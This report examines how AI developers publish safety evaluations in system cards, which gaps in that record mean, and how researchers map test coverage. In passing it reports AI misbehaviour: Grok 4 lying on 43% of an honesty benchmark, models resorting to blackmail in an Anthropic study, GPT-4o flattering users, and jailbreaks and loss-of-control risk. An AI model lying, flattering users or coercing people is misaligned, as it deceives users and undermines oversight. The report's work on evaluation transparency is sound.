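# Gaps in public safety evaluation reporting for frontier AI models, and how to choose what to evaluate next

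## What is a safety evaluation, and when is a missing result a gap?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour, usually before release, and publish some of the results. Most of these results appear in a system card (also called a model card or model report), a document that the developer publishes with a model to report its tests and limits. Developers choose most of what a system card includes, and their choices vary by model and risk. The public record is therefore incomplete, and anyone who wants to know which dangers have gone unchecked has to decide what a missing result means.

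Grok 4 shows how hard that can be. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the model in July 2025 without a system card. Nolan (2025) wrote in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed or would follow. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, wrote on X that the company had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, publicly asked which tests these were, whether xAI had run them properly, and whether the results called for more safeguards.

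An outsider could conclude only that xAI had published nothing and that Hendrycks, who was close to the company, said it had run some tests. Nobody outside could tell whether Grok 4 was dangerous or which dangers xAI had looked for. The missing model card did not prove that xAI had skipped testing. Even if Hendrycks was right, tests of dangerous capabilities would probably not have revealed that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering political questions, which users noticed within days. Finding a habit like this takes a different kind of test from the ones that measure a model's abilities.

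### Three kinds of test

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do something harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly describes these evaluations as measuring "one or more safety-relevant capabilities or behaviors" in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card*, dated 20 August 2025, contains examples of all three kinds of test.

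A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. xAI switched off Grok 4's safeguards and gave it the text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which concern faults in laboratory experiments with viruses. The version sold to businesses answered 60% correctly, against 22.1% for human experts. The safeguards have to be off because the test aims to find an upper bound on the model's ability, and a model with safeguards may refuse questions it could answer correctly. An uplift study is a related but more expensive test in which one group of people works with the AI model and a control group has only, say, web search. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model adds to what people could do anyway.

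Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. To measure honesty, xAI used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where it has an incentive to lie and records its answer. The tester then asks about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes, and compares the two. An answer counts as a lie only if the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Grok 4 lied on 43% of the questions.

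A safeguard evaluation is a test of whether the protections around a model withstand attempts at misuse. xAI wrote thousands of requests for help with serious crimes, translated them into several languages, and had another model check whether Grok 4 refused. It then repeated the exercise with "jailbreaks", which are phrasings designed to talk a model out of its rules. xAI reported these scores, among others, on a scale from 0 to 1:

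| Test | Kind | Business version (API) | Consumer version (web) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, correct answers | capability | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| CyBench hacking exercises, solved without hints | capability | 0.43 | – |
| MASK, dishonest answers | propensity | 0.43 | not listed |
| Criminal requests answered under a user's jailbreak | safeguard | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| AgentHarm, harmful multi-step tasks accepted | safeguard | 0.14 | – |

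### Models, systems and dates

The two columns separate results for the model, which is the trained network, from results for the system people use, which combines the model with its standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, tools and interface. Grok 4 scored 11 points higher on virology as a web product than through the API, and xAI did not explain the difference. The hacking result covers only the API, so a researcher who notes "Grok 4, hacking: tested" has left out that the web product has no reported result. xAI did explain one dash that does not appear above. It did not try jailbreaks through the system prompt on the web version because users cannot change that prompt. It did not explain the dashes for hacking and AgentHarm.

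Other products include several models or can run in more than one configuration. OpenAI described GPT-5 as a system of several models. Its system card focuses on two of them and has evaluations of the others in an appendix. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers a model that customers can run as a single agent or as several agents working together.

The timing of an evaluation also matters. The Frontier Model Forum places capability evaluations late in training but before the developer adds guardrails, and safeguard evaluations after that. It recommends repeating safeguard evaluations when the developer trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Tests before release cannot observe real users. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* cites an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, a fault that OpenAI's testing missed.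 Similarly, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname in the days after its launch, it searched the web and found a viral meme about an earlier Grok that had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI rewrote the prompts to fix this, Nolan reported, so any behavioural test from launch week describes a system that has since changed.

### Where results appear

System cards contain most first-party results, meaning those a developer publishes about its own model. Some developers also write risk reports, which use test results to judge whether a danger is acceptable, or publish separate reports on one class of test. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), for instance, promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences". In May 2025, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for safety scores. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model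 hallucinations and harmful content*, OpenAI described the page's contents as "a subset" of its results.

People other than a model's developer also publish results. Academics and rival companies put them in research papers. One Anthropic study, for example, found that leading models from several developers often resorted to blackmail when an experiment left them few other options. Outside evaluators write reports, and leaderboards rank many models on a single test. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists GPT-4.1 among them, although OpenAI had declined to write a system card for that model. A result missing from a system card may therefore be public elsewhere, so a search has to go beyond the card before anyone concludes that no public result exists.

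### Four kinds of gap

A disclosure gap exists when someone runs a test but does not publish the result. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A week later, the report had not appeared. If the spokesperson was right, Google had test results it had not published.

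A testing gap is a case where a usable test exists but nobody ran it on the model. Outsiders can seldom be sure of one unless the developer admits it, as xAI did for Grok 4: "We do not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities." The company reasoned that governments restrict the relevant information, which keeps most of it out of training data, and that controls on nuclear material would stop most attempts anyway. These may be good reasons to give the test a low priority, but they don't replace a result. Experts can probe a model by hand even if no good public question set exists for nuclear weapons, and companies that signed the White House commitments of 2023 had already agreed to do this for radiological risks.

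A detail gap occurs when a developer publishes a result without the information readers need to interpret it. For example, xAI wrote that "third-party testing" had found Grok 4 weaker than a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. It did not name the third party, describe the tasks or give a score, so readers cannot judge the claim.

The method gap is the hardest to fill, because no test yet measures the risk well enough to inform a decision. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI's release criterion was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty test. Grok 4 passed with a rate of 43%. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objects that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning an AI system working against human wishes on a disastrous scale. If that is right, the score is of little use in deciding whether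 to release a model, even though it is public and reasonably well explained. This would be a method gap only if no better test was available. If one was, xAI chose the wrong test, and the gap is a testing gap. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview. An analyst quoted in Transformer could not tell from OpenAI's multiple-choice biology questions whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk", and suspected that OpenAI could not tell either.

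Disclosure gaps and testing gaps look the same from outside, since both leave nothing to read. How much a blank says about testing depends on the developer's habits. Let $t$ be the chance that a developer ran a certain test, and $d$ the chance that it publishes a result once it has one. If no result appears, the chance that the developer ran the test anyway is

$$\frac{t(1-d)}{1-td}.$$

Suppose the chance $t$ that a developer ran a test is 80%. If the developer publishes nine results in ten ($d$ = 90%), a missing result lowers that chance to about 29%, so the test probably wasn't run. If it publishes only two in ten, the chance falls only slightly, to about 76%. According to AI Lab Watch, xAI's August 2025 card was the first it had published, so the lack of one in July was very weak evidence about whether xAI had tested Grok 4. In practice, outsiders don't know $t$ or $d$. $d$ also probably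 varies from one result to the next, because a company has more reason to withhold an alarming score than a reassuring one.

Outsiders can usually tell the two kinds of gap apart only when someone with inside knowledge makes a statement, and such statements arrive late and without data. In April 2025 Google would not say whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late August a spokesperson was saying that it had, according to Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’ over delayed Gemini*. For almost five months, a careful observer could only have recorded the test's status as "unknown". Similarly, after Anthropic tested OpenAI's reasoning models, OpenAI remarked that it "had found similar results internally", which confirms little more than that internal tests took place.

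### How publication became expected

The model card began as a proposal by researchers, most of them at Google. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, recommended that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses and its test results, with separate results for groups such as men and women or people with lighter and darker skin. The researchers were concerned about bias. Commercial face recognition had failed on darker-skinned women, and the errors were discovered only after the products were in use. The proposal did not address weapons or cyberattacks, and it let companies withhold proprietary details.

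In July 2023 several companies, including Google, made voluntary promises to the US government. The sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the safety evaluations conducted, including those of dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", along with effects on fairness and bias and the results of adversarial testing. This promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, and it set no deadline.

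xAI did not join that agreement. It did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit of May 2024, one of 16 companies on the UK government's list. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, binds signatories to report their models' capabilities and limitations publicly. They also undertook to explain how outsiders, governments included, take part in assessing risks. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit to society, but should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments. A blank in the public record can therefore be deliberate and within the rules. These promises were voluntary too; legal duties came later.

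Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April 2025, about three weeks after the model came out. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June. Google had called the March release a "preview" and tied the full report to general availability, so the dispute was partly about what "release" means. In August, sixty British lawmakers signed an open letter asking Google to treat a model as deployed from the day the public can use it. Transformer notes in Google's defense that the White House commitments never required a card on release day, but answers that for weeks nobody outside Google knew whether it had tested the model at all.

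OpenAI published no card with GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. This argument fits the letter of the 2023 promise, but a model can be widely used and misused without being the strongest on the market. Some safety results for GPT-4.1 appeared later, in OpenAI's hub and in the exchange of tests with Anthropic. Meta published a card for Llama 4 on time, but critics found it about as thin as Google's.

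xAI published Grok 4's card about six weeks after releasing the model. The card supplied much of the information that was missing in July. In it, xAI named biology as the area of highest concern and said it had added filters to its products against requests about biological and chemical weapons. But xAI gave no dates for the tests, and the scores are for the versions on sale in August, so the card cannot be used to confirm what Hendrycks said about testing before the launch.

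## How do researchers map which models have been tested for what?

To compare dozens of developers, researchers build a coverage map, which is a table with models down the side and risks along the top. Each cell records what anyone has published about that model and that risk. Researchers must decide what to count, and those decisions can make the headline figure several times larger or smaller.

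In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mapped 186 model releases against seven social effects, such as bias and carbon emissions. Many of the examples below come from their work because they published their rules in detail. Mapping weapons or hacking tests would follow the same steps.

### Which models get a row

A row can stand for a developer, a family of models such as Llama 3, one release within the family, or one size of that release. Reuel and colleagues selected official releases from existing lists, including a transparency index, a popular leaderboard and a report on AI safety work in China. They counted several sizes of a model launched together as one release. Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 would get separate rows if each had its own launch material.

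This fits how developers report, since one card often covers a whole launch, but it hides differences within the launch, such as those between the business and consumer versions of Grok 4. The starting lists also favour well-known models, as Reuel and colleagues concede, and well-known models attract more outside testing. A map built from these lists therefore probably overstates coverage across all available models.

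The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, uses "model" in two senses, so a table of models and their tests based on it needs more than one definition of a row. The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, generally uses "model" for all the versions that together create a risk, including the most advanced versions, those with few or no protections, and those in wide use. When the chapter compares one model with another, "model" means a single version.

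The Code also lets a developer skip or shorten parts of the assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise. The new model must also score no higher on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from minor gains that do not raise the risk, and must have no other known difference that would raise it. A blank in that model's row may therefore mean that the developer relied on another model's result. Researchers who know this is the reason should mark the cell differently from an ordinary blank.

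### Which risks get a column

Researchers usually borrow their columns from an existing list of risks. Three lists come up often, and they overlap surprisingly little:

| Risk | EU Code, four specified risks | MIT repository, 24 subdomains | Solaiman and colleagues, seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | one column with chemical, radiological and nuclear | one column with cyberattacks | none |
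| Cyberattack | own column | one column with weapons | none |
| Loss of control | own column | own column | none |
| Manipulation | own column | spread over several | none |
| Bias and unequal performance | none | two columns | two columns |
| Privacy | none | own column | own column |
| Environmental harm | none | own column | own column |
| Conditions of data workers | none | part of a column on jobs | own column |
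| Cost of building and running a model | none | none | own column |
| Welfare of AI systems | none | own column | none |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its summary that the four risks in the EU Code are the ones developers must always assess. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do, so a scam against one ordinary person would not count.

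Developers are also supposed to look for other risks, and the Code's examples include discrimination, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Bias may fail the first condition, because weaker models show it too. A researcher who uses only the four columns will miss anything developers have published about bias.

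Those columns are also broad. Grok 4's virology scores would be enough to fill its cell for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, although xAI said it had not tested for the last two.

MIT's *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is much wider. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The researchers' search found 17,288 articles, of which they screened 7,945, and experts later suggested more documents.

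Some of these subdomains make poor columns for a map of models. "Governance failure" and "competitive dynamics" describe what governments and companies do, so no test of a model could fill those cells. Others overlap. A virology test belongs under weapons development but also fits "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", so two researchers could reasonably file it in different places. The numbering also differs between sources. The paper lists cyberattacks and weapons as subdomain 4.2, but on the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, 4.2 is fraud and scams. If a map records only the number, a biological weapons test could be filed under fraud by mistake.

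The repository also depends on what earlier authors wrote about, so a risk that nobody has described yet has no subdomain of its own. Only 3% of the frameworks mention the welfare of AI systems, and 7% mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) began *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* with workshops of thirty experts. The paper lists seven categories that testers can examine before a model has a specific use: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. Five more categories, such as trust and concentration of authority, concern effects on society. The framework covers only impacts that people have already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods. None of the first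 seven categories is about weapons, cyberattack or loss of control.

Reuel and colleagues used only those seven categories, because the five wider ones depend on how people deploy a model. They looked at joint reports with outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute, but excluded them because the reports covered subjects like biosecurity. xAI's three releases score zero in every column of their map, though the virology, hacking and honesty results in Grok 4's model card would have filled several cells on a map of severe risks.

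Researchers can combine lists. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, used the MIT repository to match public benchmarks to particular harms, then grouped the harms under the four EU risks. Starting with narrow categories and grouping them later also makes sense for a coverage map, because splitting a broad column means going back to all the documents, while merging narrow ones does not.

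### Where to look, and on what date

Some blanks appear only because the search missed existing results. Reuel and colleagues ran three searches between July and October 2025. For first-party results, they collected technical reports, cards, blog posts and press releases from developers' websites. For outside research, they used an AI search tool with set terms for each column ("carbon", "CO2", "environmental" and "energy" for environmental costs) and kept only peer-reviewed papers. The third search covered leaderboards.

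Requiring peer review screens out some weak work, but it also excludes recent research that has not yet been reviewed. A map of tests for severe risks with the same requirement would miss many of the reports that government institutes and nonprofits publish on their own websites, and those reports may be the only outside evidence on a model.

The same experiment often appears in a paper, on a web page and on a leaderboard. Reuel and colleagues merged these duplicates where they could recognise them. Some reports omit the source of their numbers, so a few duplicates may remain and inflate the count.

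A map also needs a date, because its entries change. Grok 4's row would have been blank in July 2025 and partly full by the end of August. Reuel and colleagues used the latest version of each document, assuming that newer versions are more complete. This is reasonable for finding out what is public now, but it doesn't show whether developers published on time, because a card that came out six weeks late looks the same as one from launch day. Checking that requires two dates in each row, one for the model's release and one for the report's.

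The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares companies' safety frameworks (their published policies on severe risks) with the EU Code. It gives the version and date of each framework, so readers can tell when a comparison has gone out of date.

### How to fill a cell

The simplest method is to mark each benchmark yes or no for each developer. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) mainly sorts benchmark questions automatically by the EU Code's categories, but it also includes a table of this kind. The table ticks which of 23 benchmarks appear in the public documents of five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a tick for SecureBio, for example. Ticks are quick to record and easy to check, but this table doesn't show which of OpenAI's models was tested, when, or how it scored.

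Reuel and colleagues scored how much detail developers and outside testers reported, on a scale from 0 to 3. A report gets 0 if it does not mention the subject or mentions it only in general terms, 1 for a vague statement such as "We check for X", 2 for a concrete method or result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail that a reader could understand the test properly or repeat it. xAI's remark about an unnamed third party's cyberattack tests would get a 1, while its virology scores would get at least a 2.

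The scale gives a report a 1 for environmental costs if it states the type of chips and the length of training, because someone could estimate the costs from these, even if the developer never evaluated them. A developer that says it ran no test gets the same 0 as one that says nothing. Reuel and colleagues found no such statement, but xAI's sentence about nuclear and radiological capabilities is one. It is better to mark these admissions separately, since they point to a testing gap.

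Expert grades can take more into account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives companies percentage scores on weighted criteria, with written reasons and quotations. Microsoft received 0% for having and publishing a model of how each risk could lead to harm. The reason given is that Microsoft mentions "mapping" risks in general but gives no evidence of a model for any particular risk. The relevant passage from Microsoft's document is quoted, so readers can disagree with the grade. These grades are for policies, but experts could grade test reports in the same way. This would take longer, and the total would depend on the weights they chose.

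A letter grade is not always an expert's opinion. Emmerson and colleagues calculate theirs from the results of 19 benchmarks, and let users decide how much a model's general ability should count against it. If $s$ is the safety score, $c$ the capability score (both out of 100) and $w$ the weight on capability, the final score is

$$s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}.$$

For example, two models might both have a safety score of 80 but capability scores of 20 and 60. At $w=0$ both get 80. At $w=0.5$ the weaker model still gets 80 and the stronger one drops to 57. This reflects the idea that the same bad behaviour matters more in a more capable model, and the user chooses how much more by setting $w$.

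### Do two people fill it the same way?

Deciding between a 1 and a 2 takes judgement, so researchers have two people score some of the same cells separately. Sixteen volunteers did the scoring for Reuel and colleagues, with two volunteers scoring each of 390 cells. The two scores matched in 333 of these cells (85.4%) and differed by one point in 42. In two cells, one volunteer gave a 0 and the other a 3. The volunteers discussed their disagreements, and a lead author settled them.

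Raw agreement can be misleading when most cells are empty. If two people each put 0 in nine cells out of ten and 2 in the rest, entirely at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The version for ordered scores treats a gap between 0 and 3 as worse than a gap between 2 and 3. Reuel and colleagues got 0.75 for reports published with a model and 0.83 for later ones, which is decent for a task like this. Some of them had contributed to models or evaluations in the map, as they disclose, so the double scoring matters more than usual.

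### What the percentage is a percentage of

Suppose a researcher has scored three invented models from 0 to 3:

| Model | Biology | Cyber | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

How much of this map is covered? There are at least four defensible ways to work it out:

| What counts | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
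| Cells scoring 2 or more | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| Cells with any mention | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Cells scoring 2 or more, with C entered as nine sizes | 3 of 44 | 7% |
| Cells scoring 2 or more, with A, B and C weighted by use at 70, 20 and 10% | 0.7 × 2/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 0/4 | 40% |

The developers have published the same things in every line. The 7% comes from splitting C into nine rows, which counts one developer's lack of published results nine times. Adding columns can also lower the figure. If the researcher adds the seven social categories and finds nothing in them, 25% becomes 3 of 33, or 9%. A coverage figure means little without its denominator, so anyone quoting one should state the rows, columns and minimum score used.

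The right denominator depends on the question. Counting each release once suits a question about developers' habits. Weighting releases by use shows how much everyday use involves models with published results, although reliable usage figures for closed models are hard to get. For weapons risks, I expect weighting by use to mislead, because a single dangerous user can choose model C.

Two of the three models have a usable biology result, and none has one for loss of control or manipulation. Anyone deciding what to test next needs to know this, and the table shows it, while a single percentage such as the 25% does not.

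### What a full cell leaves open

Even a careful map covers only what is public, so a blank may still hide a private test.

A high score doesn't mean that the test was good, either. Reuel and colleagues say they checked whether reporting was present and did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. A developer could earn a 3 by describing a badly chosen test in great detail. The objection to xAI's use of an honesty test as its criterion for loss of control would not lower xAI's score.

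A full row also doesn't mean that a model is safe. Grok 4's virology result is worrying, but a reassuring result would have filled the same cell. Among the developers that Reuel and colleagues mapped, Google had the highest average score for its own reporting, and xAI was among those that scored zero. In the index by Emmerson and colleagues, which scores how models behave, xAI gets a C+ and Google a C. The two projects cover different risks at different times, so they don't contradict each other, but someone who read the reporting scores as safety scores would have expected Google to do better than xAI in the index.

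People seem to make this kind of mistake. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore their index and then answer questions about it. Twenty said they understood what the score meant, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

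## Which developers publish safety results, and for how many of their models?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish more safety results than most developers, though in 2025 OpenAI published none for one of its models and Google published results for one of its models weeks late. Nine large Chinese developers have published results for only a few of their hundreds of releases. Many companies that build products on someone else's model have published none. These findings come from separate counts with different rules, so their percentages can't be ranked together.

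### Seven flagship models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, has the simplest count. For seven well-known models, it shows which benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) the developer reported. One table covers nine benchmarks of general ability, such as hard science questions and software repairs. The other covers nine benchmarks of "responsible AI", which includes safety, security, fairness and factual accuracy.

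| Model | Developer | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | | 36 of 63 | 5 of 63 |

In the responsible-AI table, 58 of the 63 cells (92%) are empty, compared with 27 cells in the capability table. Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with more than two responsible-AI results. GPT-5.2 has one, for StrongREJECT, which measures how much real help a model gives with forbidden requests after a jailbreak. No other model in the table has a StrongREJECT score. Stanford HAI pointed out the same imbalance in its 2024 and 2025 editions.

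A developer with an empty cell here may still have run safety tests. Of the Grok 4 results discussed earlier, only the Cybench hacking score would have earned xAI a mark, because the other tests are not among the nine. OpenAI has one mark, yet the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits the company with "comparatively broad risk assessment". Google has no marks for Gemini 3, although its own reports had the highest average score in the map of social effects by Reuel and colleagues.

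The choice of columns explains some of this. None of the nine benchmarks measures privacy, energy use or whether a model evades human control, so even thorough tests of these would not appear in the table. Some columns may also be out of date. BBQ, the benchmark for social bias, dates from 2021, and several others date from 2024. OpenAI includes MakeMePay, in which one model tries to persuade another to give it money, in its public collection of tests but did not report it for GPT-5.2. If a developer replaces an old benchmark with a harder one, its testing improves, but its cell for the old benchmark is empty.

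Stanford HAI draws a narrower conclusion, which the table does support. Developers run internal evaluations, alignment tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), but they rarely report results on benchmarks that their competitors also use, so readers can't compare models. If one developer reports that its model refused 95% of harmful requests and another reports 90% on a different set, the first model may be safer, or its requests may have been easier to recognise as harmful. Outsiders can't tell which unless they test both models on the same requests.

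Some safety properties are hard to measure in a standard way. A measure of fairness that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic, as Stanford HAI points out, so a single score for "bias" may not be very useful. This difficulty is a weaker reason for not reporting jailbreak results, because testers can try the same jailbreaks on almost any chatbot.

Outside evaluators have produced some of the missing comparisons. On AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark, several leading models earned ratings of "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, and every model tested did worse under jailbreaks. Stanford HAI's table includes only results that developers report, so it leaves out outside scores like these.

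### Nine Chinese developers and 857 releases

The seven models in that table are flagships, which attract the most questions about safety. A developer's other releases are better evidence of its habits. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, published a review of 857 releases made between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

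SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to a particular model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, The Indian Express reported. Only nine, or 1.1%, had a result at or before launch. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, a Russian-language news report on the study, adds that 16 releases got their results afterwards. Put together, the published figures look like this:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
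|---|---|---|
| A result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A result after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| A result, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| Not accounted for | 13 | 1.5% |

News coverage of the study does not explain the 13 releases in the last row. Their documents may mention safety in terms too general to count as a result.

A release counted as having safety results only if its developer had published a number or a substantive finding about a named model, on a subject such as harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report, the researchers recorded each model's release date, its licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports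 for results.

According to Arab48, a general DeepSeek document describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk. None of this counts under the rule, because a reader cannot connect it to a result for a specific model. Such a statement would have scored 1 out of 3 on the scale that Reuel and colleagues used. The rule may also miss some real results, because the subjects named in the coverage do not include bias or factual accuracy. A release that reported only a bias score could therefore have counted as a blank.

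SemiAnalysis also did not count a main model's result toward its other sizes and versions. If a developer launched one large model and four smaller ones but tested only the large one, SemiAnalysis would record no result for four of the five. Reuel and colleagues would have counted the launch once, as covered. The stricter rule has some merit because not every result carries over to smaller models. A weapons test on the large model probably gives a rough upper limit for a smaller one from the same training, but a refusal test does not, since the smaller model may be easier to persuade.

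The rule lowers the percentage, but it probably doesn't explain most of the missing results. Suppose that each launch contained five versions on average, and that all 31 results belonged to different launches. The 857 releases would become about 171 launches, of which 18% would have a result and 5% would have one on time. Excluding the 116 research models would make even less difference. Of the remaining 741 models, which were meant for products, at most 4.2% would have a result.

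A five-year average could also hide a recent improvement, since hardly anyone expected a safety report in 2021. Antipov reports that among reasoning models, a newer type that works through intermediate steps before answering, 93% of releases had no published result. The remaining share, about 7%, is twice the rate for the whole sample but still very low.

The median delay for the 16 late results was 42 days, and the longest was 349. xAI took about six weeks to publish Grok 4's model card, so delays of this length are not unique to China. The median excludes releases that still have no result. If some of those eventually get one, the typical delay will be longer than 42 days.

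The reports published at launch were narrow. Four of the nine described how the model behaved, and only three documents covered its abilities in cyberattack or biology. SemiAnalysis found no leading text model from a major Chinese developer with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, though Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest.

### Do Chinese developers publish less than American ones?

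American companies probably publish safety results for a larger share of their models than the 3.6% in the SemiAnalysis study, but the Indian Express notes that the study gave no comparable figures for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some major launches, but calculating a percentage would require counting their minor releases too. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every model OpenAI and Google have released since 2021, including small and experimental ones. Both companies would exceed 3.6% for their flagship models, but their figures for the rest are harder to guess.

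The responsible-AI column in Stanford HAI's table is empty for DeepSeek's model, as it is for Google's, Meta's and xAI's. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank even the nine Chinese companies by safety, because the companies name and divide their versions differently.

The study measured whether developers disclosed safety results, not whether they ran tests, as Baptista notes in a Reuters report on it, *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. Direct evidence shows that some models without published results were tested. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, a newsletter issue about China's state-backed telecommunications research institute, describes the institute's July 2025 evaluations of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. The institute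 rated nine of the models medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable". But most of its reported results are anonymous, so readers cannot tell which model had which problem.

SemiAnalysis would not count results like these, and they are not much use to a customer choosing a model. But they weaken any claim that Chinese models go untested. A blank for these developers mostly means that they do not publish safety results.

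China's rules give developers little reason to change this. According to SemiAnalysis, the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers of the most advanced models to assess or publish the risks posed by those models' capabilities. The government's latest safety framework lists dangers such as models that deceive evaluators, but imposes no duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

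### Agents built on tested models

An AI agent is a system that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, for instance by browsing websites, editing files or sending messages. Most companies that sell agents did not train the underlying model, so an agent can easily reach the public with a well-documented model but no published test of the agent itself.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers started from 95 candidates and kept agents that could act with some independence, were open to the public, and had either many users or a prominent developer. Twelve were chat applications, five worked mainly through a browser, and 13 automated tasks for businesses. The researchers read public documents and did not test the agents.

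Four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, but the findings name all four.) The researchers found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, so buyers were more likely to find information about an agent's performance than about its failures.

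The index also has eight fields per agent for safety, evaluation and social impact, which cover protections and known incidents as well as tests. Of the 240 fields across all agents, 135 were empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight. The agents from Moonshot and Manus had information in one each. The share of empty fields was 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

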